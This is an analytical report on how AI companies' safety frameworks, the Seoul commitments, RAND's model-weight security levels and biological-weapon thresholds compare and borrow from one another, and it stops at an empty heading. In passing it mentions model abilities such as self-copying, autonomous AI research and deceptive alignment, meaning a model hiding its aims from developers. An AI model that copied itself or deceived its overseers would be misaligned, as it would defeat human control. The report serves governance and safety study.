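# What later AI safety frameworks took from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

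## The first three policies and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its AI models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or carrying out cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024. Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had promised to publish frameworks, and most of them did. Some of what they published resembles the first three policies, with similar tiers, similar testing intervals and sometimes the same wording.

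Most frameworks have an if-then form. If a test shows that a model has a certain dangerous ability, then the company must have a certain safeguard in place before it goes further. This form is useful because nobody knows beforehand which model will be the first to have a given ability. Strong safeguards cost a lot, and some do not exist yet, so a company that required them for every model would release almost nothing. A company that waited until the danger was obvious would have to choose its safeguards in the middle of a product launch, when it has a strong incentive to choose cheap ones. An if-then rule lets a company set the standard early and pay for the safeguards only when a model needs them.

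The level of ability that triggers the rule is called a capability threshold. The rule works only if someone notices when a model has reached the threshold, which is hard. A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of a model, and Anthropic (2023) conceded in the first policy that nobody could yet put an upper limit on what such models can do.

### The first versions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It covers only catastrophes, meaning events on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic deals with bias, misinformation and privacy in other work. The policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered tiers of safeguards loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 is for systems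 that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are still too unreliable for those abilities to be of practical use. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model needs ASL-3 once access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow, or once it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, reasoning that rules written in 2023 for systems nobody had built would not last, and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

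Anthropic judges whether a model is below ASL-3 by what it could do after further training and tooling worth up to 1 percent of its original training cost. A model's refusals don't help it stay below ASL-3, because that sum is almost certainly enough to remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and someone who stole the model could do this. For self-copying, Anthropic specified a 50 percent success rate across a list of tasks.

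Each level requires two sets of measures. Containment measures address the danger of having the model at all, above all the theft of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They must be in place before training continues. Deployment measures address the model's use and must be in place before release. For ASL-3, Anthropic promised security good enough that criminals and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could do so only at significant expense. It also promised to release an ASL-3 model only if leading specialists had spent many dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from it and had failed.

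The testing schedule is based on effective compute, a measure of training effort that combines computing power with better methods. Anthropic committed to test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger point. If a model was just over six times short at one test, it would not trigger a warning, but after a fourfold increase it would still be short by a factor of about 1.5 at the next test. That margin allows training to continue while staff run the tests.

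If a warning does go off and the containment measures for the higher level are ready, Anthropic activates them and carries on. If they are not ready, it pauses training and works out whether the test was overcautious. If it was, Anthropic writes new tests and revises the document before training resumes. If the model really is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If a model has already passed the threshold, the company locks down the weights and its leadership considers deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It kept one exception, for an emergency in which a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for policies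 of this kind, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable thing in the company's policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, sets out risk levels in a grid, whereas Anthropic uses a single ladder. It defines low, medium, high and critical risk for each of four categories, which are cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In model autonomy, a medium model can string actions together and acquire resources, such as by renting a server. A high model can carry out open-ended research tasks that would be a significant step towards improving itself. A critical model can do AI research with no human involved, or survive and copy itself in the wild. The framework defines catastrophe much as Anthropic does, as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm to or the death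 of many people.

OpenAI gives every model two scores in each category. The pre-mitigation score comes from testing versions without safeguards, including versions that its staff have deliberately trained for the misuse in question. The post-mitigation score comes from running the same tests with the safeguards on. The pre-mitigation score determines how well OpenAI must guard the model against theft, with hardened security required at "high". The post-mitigation score must be "medium" or below for OpenAI to release the model, and "high" or below for it to continue development. A model that scores "high" without safeguards can therefore still be released if refusals, monitoring or a restriction to trusted customers bring it down to "medium". Using the same scale to measure both the danger and the effect of the safeguards means that the decision to release rests on OpenAI's own judgement of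 its safeguards.

OpenAI's framework sets the lowest compute threshold for testing of the three, requiring tests whenever effective compute more than doubles or there is a major algorithmic advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework treats a pause as a last resort. Its scorecard contains only sample entries, with X and Y in place of the percentages.

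Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company's announcement (2024) dates to 17 May, identifies paths by which a model could contribute to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so. Google DeepMind calls each such set a Critical Capability Level (CCL), its name for a capability threshold. Version 1.0 has seven CCLs across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. One of the two for cybersecurity is the ability to let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. The first of the two for machine learning research is the ability to significantly speed up AI progress at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace at which algorithms improve.

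Google DeepMind lists its safeguards separately from its thresholds, on two numbered scales, one for security and one for deployment. Security levels run from 0, ordinary industry practice, to 4, at which people generally have no access to the model weights. Google DeepMind noted rough equivalents for levels 1 to 4 on a scale by the research organisation RAND. Deployment levels run from 0 to 3. Level 0 is general safety training and filtering. Level 1 adds safeguards that target the specific dangerous ability. At level 2, a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough for its setting, sets how robust the safeguards must be, and the model is released only after a team of attackers has tested them against that target. Level 3 requires high confidence that nobody can get at the ability, and the company described the technical means for that as an open research problem.

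Version 1.0 did not assign a security or deployment level to any CCL, and Google DeepMind listed that mapping as future work. The rule for stopping was also soft. If a model triggered the early warning tests before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause development or deployment or add protocols such as more precise tests. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the document often uses the word "aim" but never "commit". The description is fair. Google DeepMind had called the framework exploratory and planned to have it working by early 2025, so it had promised less than Anthropic from the start.

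### What the three companies changed afterwards

None of these first versions is still in force, and a framework from 2025 may copy a rule that its inventor had already dropped.

Anthropic dropped several details of its original policy in version 2.0, released in October 2024. The latest round of tests had finished three days late, and Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed work. It also removed the sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not support so exact a figure. "ASL" now referred to a set of safeguards instead of a kind of model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still opens with its central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

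Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional form of that promise. In the current text, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one stopped to build safeguards while the others continued without any, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot promise to do alone.

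Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, and it must then match them. If a single competitor has a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations holds. That makes the pledge much weaker than it was in 2023, when it depended on Anthropic's own test results and not on what competitors did.

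The revisions since then have been smaller. Version 3.1, of April 2026, stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Two more versions followed, and on 2 December 2026 Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4, of 8 July, as current. On 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), combines proposals for legislation with an account of Anthropic's voluntary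 steps. The company paused these releases even though it had weakened its pledge to pause in February, so a company may do more or less than the wording of its framework suggests.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, from February 2025, added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model hides its real aims from its developers. By version 3.0, from September 2025, the policy also covered harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, from 17 April, adds Tracked Capability Levels, a lower set of thresholds for risks that are significant but less than severe. It keeps several security levels, but a single procedure for applying and reviewing safeguards has replaced the four deployment levels. Instead of testing at a fixed interval, the company now runs its full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again if a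 later version is materially more capable.

Version 3.1 also has rules for deciding when a risk is acceptable. In these rules, Google DeepMind takes other companies into account, much as Anthropic does. It reasons that if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Anthropic had ruled out this argument in 2023, writing in a footnote to its first policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

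Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, has fewer risk levels. The passages reprinted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, use two thresholds, High and Critical. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model; at Critical, it also needs them during development. Version 2 drops persuasion from the tracked categories, leaving biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

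### What the Seoul text asks for

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) are voluntary and fit on about two pages. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework is supposed to show how the signatory will meet the commitments, which are set out in eight numbered paragraphs.

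The first five Seoul commitments are about managing risk. Signatories agree to assess their models' risks throughout the life cycle, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training (paragraph I). They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how they chose them, give concrete examples, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one (II). They describe the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds, including robust security for unreleased model weights (III). They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme they commit not to develop or deploy it at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold (IV). They also keep investing in their ability to do all this (V).

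The other three paragraphs deal with accountability. Signatories assign roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company (VI). They report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit (VII). They explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the models and the framework (VIII).

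Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments comes closest to Anthropic's original pause rule, and by that measure version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy looks like a step back from the commitments as well as from its 2023 policy. But the signatories reserved the right to change their approach as long as they publicly explained why, and Anthropic did explain. The commitments also apply only to "frontier" models, defined as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a company whose models trail the leaders can argue that it has nothing to report on yet.

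The details that the governments and companies left open are just as important for tracing influence. The Seoul text specifies no testing interval, number of tiers, security scale or list of risks such as biology or cyberattacks. Signatories may also define thresholds by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, rather than by capabilities.

### Who has published

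The UK government added further organisations to its list in February 2025, and 20 have now signed. METR counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025. Its index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, already listed the same 12 companies in March 2025, a few weeks after the Paris deadline. The index also covers the signatories that had not published. The deadline prompted a burst of publication, but by METR's count no other signatory published a framework during the rest of 2025.

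| Signatory | Signed | Framework, by METR's records to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2024 | *Frontier Model Safety Framework* |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
| Cohere | May 2024 | *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* |
| G42 | May 2024 | *Frontier AI Safety Framework* |
| Google | May 2024 | *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind) |
| IBM | May 2024 | None; a summary of existing governance practices |
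| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None |
| Meta | May 2024 | *Frontier AI Framework* |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | None |
| Naver | May 2024 | *AI Safety Framework* |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | *Preparedness Framework* |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | None for severe risks; a framework for AI on devices |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None |
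| xAI | May 2024 | *Risk Management Framework* |
| Zhipu AI | May 2024 | None |
| 01.AI | Later | None |
| Magic | Later | *AGI Readiness Policy* |
| MiniMax | Later | None |
| NVIDIA | Later | *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* |

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, still found no published framework from Zhipu, a Chinese developer.

Publishing a framework is also an easy standard to meet. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the 12 documents, with none in Naver's, Cohere's or NVIDIA's. This doesn't necessarily breach the Seoul text, which gives signatories wide freedom to define a threshold, but it leaves those three frameworks without the capability condition that would trigger action under an if-then rule.

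### Telling borrowing from coincidence

Anthropic described its policy as an example that might inspire other companies, and OpenAI encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches, so saying that a later framework copied them is not an accusation. Copying is hard to recognise, because two companies that write about the same problem will produce similar documents even if neither has read the other's. It helps to distinguish three grades of similarity: the same phrase or number, the same structure, and the same topic.

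A shared phrase or number is the strongest evidence of borrowing, because the same idea could be expressed in many other ways. There is already an example in the first three policies. In September 2023, Anthropic separated the risks of "active use" of a model from the risks of merely possessing it, and called the measures against the latter containment. OpenAI's framework, published three months later, has "containment measures" for risks of possession and "deployment mitigations" for risks from "active use". Both companies also set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's introduction acknowledged other organisations' Responsible Scaling Policies, so there is little doubt that it took these elements from Anthropic.

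Numbers need more care than phrases because policies can use the same figure for different purposes. Six appears in both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's first versions. Anthropic used a sixfold buffer but scheduled tests more often, after every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind used six for both the buffer and the testing interval, so a model that only just escaped a warning at one test could reach the threshold by the next. A later company that writes "6x" has copied one of these rules, and the surrounding sentence shows which.

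Two frameworks share a structure when they have the same parts in the same arrangement, even if the wording differs. The more unusual the arrangement, the stronger the evidence that one borrowed from the other. A scale from low to critical is weak evidence, since computer security specialists have long graded software flaws that way. Two separate scales of numbered levels, one for security and one for deployment, are stronger evidence. Neither the problem nor the Seoul text requires that design, so a company that uses it has probably seen it elsewhere.

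A shared topic is very weak evidence that a later framework borrowed from the first three policies. Every signatory of the Seoul commitments promised to cover thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, conditions for stopping, internal responsibilities and the role of outsiders. A company that wrote its framework from the Seoul text alone would end up with most of the same headings as Anthropic. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* presents the shared themes as elaborations of the Seoul objectives. Laws have since added to the pressure to cover the same topics. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, safety frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The Seoul text does not mention biology or cyberattacks, but companies that consult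 the same specialists are likely to arrive at the same worries about them.

The topics in the Seoul commitments may well come from the first three policies. Before Seoul, the British government had promoted what it called responsible capability scaling, and Google DeepMind's version 1.0 lists the parts of that idea: identifying dangerous capability levels, testing for them, planning safeguards in advance, and involving outsiders where appropriate. The Seoul commitments cover much the same steps in much the same order. But because every signatory agreed to the same text, sharing these topics doesn't show that any particular company worked from Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's document.

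Even an exact match between two companies' frameworks does not always identify the source, because both may have taken the phrase from a third party. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, now called METR, for substantial advice on its policy, and Google DeepMind thanked METR for its expertise. Both also drew on RAND's work on securing model weights. Revisions to the policies can help trace a borrowing. Anthropic dropped the three-month interval from its policy in October 2024, and Google DeepMind's current version does not include the four deployment levels, so if a later framework still has either of them, that points to an early text as the source and gives a rough date for the version used.

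## RAND's security levels for model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring. The Seoul commitments therefore call for robust security for unreleased weights, but "robust" could mean anything from good passwords to armed guards. Several companies have defined the word more exactly using a scale from RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States.

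RAND (2024) set out the scale in a report by Sella Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley, all of RAND, and Dan Lahav of the company Pattern Labs. They concentrated on weights because stealing them gives a thief the most for the least effort. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, while someone with the weights could run such a model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies.

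*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal weights or help someone steal them, in nine groups. Some are mundane, such as breaking in through software that nobody has updated or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others include bribery, wiretaps, getting an accomplice hired, an armed break-in and a military takeover. The report also gives experts' estimates, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how feasible each route would be for five classes of attacker against an average technology company. Eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but open to at least one of the two strongest.

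Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each level is a goal, so a system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers of the third class. For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, which lists the minimum concrete measures a system would need. A measure against a particular route of attack is generally first required at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that route, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

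| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access; decoy systems that expose intruders |
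| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; special processors that protect weights in use |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

The hardware limit at SL4 works because the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes more than eleven days, which gives guards time to notice. The experts disagreed about this measure, and some thought it both ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but at the top of the scale their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop anybody to believing that nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet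 possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND left companies and governments to decide which security level each model needs. The answer depends on what the model can do and on whether similar abilities are already available elsewhere.

### How the scale entered Google DeepMind's framework

In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind equated its own security level 1 with roughly RAND's level 3, its level 2 with RAND's levels 3 to 4, its level 3 with RAND's level 4, and its level 4 with RAND's level 5. The "RAND L3.5" that appears in some copies of the text is "RAND L3." followed by the footnote number 5, and that footnote links to RAND's 2023 interim report.

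The dates also point to the interim report. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 on 17 May 2024. In the following days, the forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* still called RAND's final report "forthcoming", and RAND presented it as new on 30 May in its newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). However, Google DeepMind's staff may have known something of the final text. RAND thanked Vijay Bolina among its experts, and Google DeepMind thanked him among the contributors to version 1.0.

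In version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its own security levels with RAND's and cited the final report. It also assigned a security level to each misuse threshold for the first time, with SL2 for CBRN weapons and for cyberattacks. SL2 is lower than any RAND level that version 1.0 had listed as equivalent to one of Google DeepMind's own. The company did not necessarily lower its standard, because the earlier equivalents referred to RAND's interim scale and version 1.0 had not tied them to any capability.

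In version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for models that give enough help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Someone who stole such a model could use it to build much more powerful ones.

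The case for stopping at SL2 is weakest for CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help have few or moderate resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal the weights as a major criminal group could. But such a group could steal the weights and then sell them or put them online, and Google DeepMind mentions leaks as a danger in the same entry. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but it expects automated defences to improve as well and judges that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. For manipulation, it argues that the harm happens more slowly and that society can defend itself.

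In version 3.1 (April 2026), Google DeepMind moved all three misuse thresholds from SL2 to a new "Security Level 2+" and left the assignments of SL3 and SL4 unchanged. The new level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and against well-resourced outsiders who don't work for a state. The measures include teams dedicated to insider risk, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. RAND had assigned most of these attackers to SL3, and had warned that SL2 left out insiders, one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Google DeepMind has therefore moved towards SL3 without promising to reach it. It also kept its argument that CBRN attackers are unlikely to be capable thieves, which fits poorly with the new measures.

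### What Google DeepMind's numbers commit it to

A company can name a RAND level without committing to the measures RAND lists for it. Since version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind has specified that it uses the levels to refer to their underlying principles, not the benchmarks, and that it expects the concrete measures to "evolve substantially". It quotes RAND's warning that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

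That is a fair reading of RAND, which wanted security teams to adapt the lists to their own systems. But it leaves out the part of the scale that an outsider could check most easily. An auditor can find out whether several people must approve access to the weights, but has to use judgement to decide whether a system would probably stop a criminal group.

Google DeepMind may also accept less than the recommended level if it judges the security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. For SL4, it stresses that the whole frontier AI field must adopt the recommendation, and it expects all its recommended levels to have limited benefit for society unless the entire field applies them. This argument has some merit, since a thief who fails at one company can try another with an equally capable model. It also makes the strictest level in the framework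 more a proposal to the industry than a promise by Google.

The company admits that RAND did not design the scale for models that speed up AI research, and says it uses the scale because it is the most useful reference available. One limitation is that the scale covers only model weights, while a company whose models are improving its research has other things worth stealing. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the methods behind AI systems are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them.

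### Magic, Anthropic and OpenAI

Magic, an AI coding start-up, cites RAND's report in its *AGI Readiness Policy*. Such a citation is good evidence of where a company looked for advice, but it does not by itself commit the company to stopping any particular class of attacker, as a numbered level would.

Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, defines the security part of each level by the type of attacker, much as RAND does. ASL-2 means security against opportunistic attackers, ASL-3 against attackers who don't work for a state, and ASL-4 against states. The wording is also similar. Anthropic requires ASL-2 security that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", and RAND's SL2 is a system that "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts".

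The two scales differ at level 3, however. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, even those whom no state had recruited, whereas protection against insiders is one of the main goals of RAND's SL3. Treating ASL-3 and SL3 as the same standard therefore overstates what Anthropic promised.

Anthropic came closest to RAND in its plans for ASL-3 security, published in October 2024. The plans don't name a RAND level, but they list many of the same measures as RAND's benchmark for SL3, published five months earlier, including decoy systems, a programme against insider threats, approval by several people for access to weights, and searches of the premises for intruders. Both lists also include "software inventory management", meaning a record of all the software in use. So many matches make it likely that Anthropic's staff had consulted RAND's list or the people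 who wrote it, although security specialists would know each of these measures anyway. Anthropic described the plans as non-binding, so they did not commit the company to RAND's measures.

By July 2026 Anthropic was also using one of RAND's levels. In version 3.4 of its policy, it calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds. The first is for models that can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and the second is for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams in fields such as AI itself. But SL4 appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to reach it. For the weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For automated research, it promises to complete ambitious research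 projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

OpenAI has described particular practices instead. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, the company said in October 2023 that it was investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. It shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, and other customers used its most capable models through an online interface. Outsiders can learn from the statement who holds copies of the weights, but not how strong an attacker OpenAI expects to stop.

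### Why a shared level is weak evidence of copying

RAND's scale is public, so two frameworks that use its levels may have taken them from RAND independently. This applies to G42's four security levels, to the RAND level in METR's example text, and to the pioneers themselves. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend SL4 for models that automate AI research, and both say that the whole industry has to act. Google DeepMind attached SL4 to this ability in February 2025, well before version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, but the earlier date doesn't show that Anthropic copied the idea.

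The SL4 level clearly comes from RAND, but the decision to require it for automated AI research does not, because RAND left such decisions to others. Both companies could still have made that decision independently, since states would badly want to steal such a model and SL4 is the first level on RAND's scale that covers states. In version 2.2, Anthropic already required protection against theft by states for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, which it called ASL-4.

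RAND's work also drew on the companies. It cited the first frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that its levels were in line with existing policies like these, and offered the levels as a rough blueprint for the security details those policies lacked. Its interviewees included 14 senior company employees, so some of the measures it listed may have come from the same companies that later adopted them.

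Details that RAND did not supply are therefore better evidence that a framework borrowed from a particular company. A later framework with a "Security Level 2+" would almost certainly have taken the label from Google DeepMind, since RAND's scale has no such level. The same is true of the descriptions that Google DeepMind wrote for its own levels in version 1.0 and dropped nine months later.

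## The threshold for help with biological weapons

Companies could take their security levels from RAND, but they had to write their own thresholds for biological weapons. The thresholds they wrote are still similar. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) that its members' thresholds are typically "slight variations" on a single one. A model meets that threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

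The threshold focuses on people with little training because helping them adds more danger than helping an expert make a known weapon. Google DeepMind (2024) argued in version 1.0 of its framework that many biological threats are out of reach for non-experts because they lack the knowledge, so a model that supplies it could leave society much more vulnerable to malicious amateurs. Experts, as OpenAI pointed out in 2023, already have the knowledge and have reputations to protect.

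### How the wording changed

Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of September 2023 applied to any attacker, though Anthropic expected non-state attackers to benefit first. OpenAI was the first of the three to mention novices, three months later. It described a novice as "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" and gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of such training. Google DeepMind referred to a "non-expert" in May 2024, and Anthropic referred to people with "basic technical backgrounds" that October.

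The table shows this threshold in the frameworks of seven companies. "By" before a month means that METR had already listed the framework in that month. For the four companies with such dates, the wording comes from 2025 reprints by METR or the Forum. "None" means that the threshold itself includes no baseline.

| Date | Framework | Who is helped | How much | Compared with | Towards what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
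| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Any attacker | "Substantially" higher risk | Search engines and textbooks | A deliberate catastrophe |
| December 2023 | OpenAI beta, "high" | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field | "Meaningfully improved" assistance | Textbooks and search engines, named under "low" | Creating a CBRN threat |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | A non-expert | "Significantly" | Other means | Developing known biological threats |
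| By August 2024 | Magic | A malicious non-expert | "Expert-level guidance" | None | Synthesising a viable pandemic agent |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly" | Online resources of 2023 | Making or obtaining CBRN weapons, and deploying them |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | An actor with few resources | "Significantly" | None | A mass casualty event |
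| By March 2025 | Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material" uplift | Public research and tools | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon |
| By March 2025 | Microsoft, "high" | A medium-skilled actor, for example with a science education | "Meaningful" uplift | Tools and information now available | Developing and delivering a known CBRN threat |
| By March 2025 | G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | "Enabling" | None | Developing a biological weapon |
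| April 2025 | OpenAI 2, "high" | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools of 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Actors with low to medium resources | "Uplift" | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | As in October 2024 | "Significantly" | None | Making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe |

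### Small differences with large effects

The thresholds are worded similarly, but some of the differences change which models cross them. A model crosses OpenAI's threshold once a novice can create a known threat with its help. Amazon's requires that the person can "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold well before Amazon's.

Google DeepMind has also changed what it means by a weak attacker. In 2024 it meant someone who lacked training, but since February 2025 it has meant someone who lacks resources. The newer definition includes a trained virologist working alone with little money, and no longer includes a rich novice.

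The amount of help is the vaguest part of the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum noted that its members wrote "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without an agreed definition, which leaves each developer to judge how much uplift is acceptable and makes the frameworks hard to compare. Two companies with identically worded thresholds could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has reached them. That judgement can affect whether a model is released. OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a model at its high level without sufficient safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI executives expected some successors of o3 to reach that level.

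Google DeepMind dropped the adjective in version 3.0, but someone still has to decide what counts as "severe scale". The threshold also measures harm in "reference scenarios" without describing them.

The baseline matters just as much. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while Microsoft compares it with what is available now, including models whose weights anyone can download. If one of those public models would already let a novice make a weapon, a second, equally capable model would give the novice no uplift by Microsoft's comparison but a great deal by OpenAI's.

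A moving baseline can therefore hide a growing danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but the Forum left the choice between the two open. It warned that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others carried on with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also doesn't reflect changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

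In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI uses both approaches. It judges whether a model has crossed the threshold against the fixed baseline. But if another company has released a similarly capable model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires. It must first confirm that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

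### Experts and new agents

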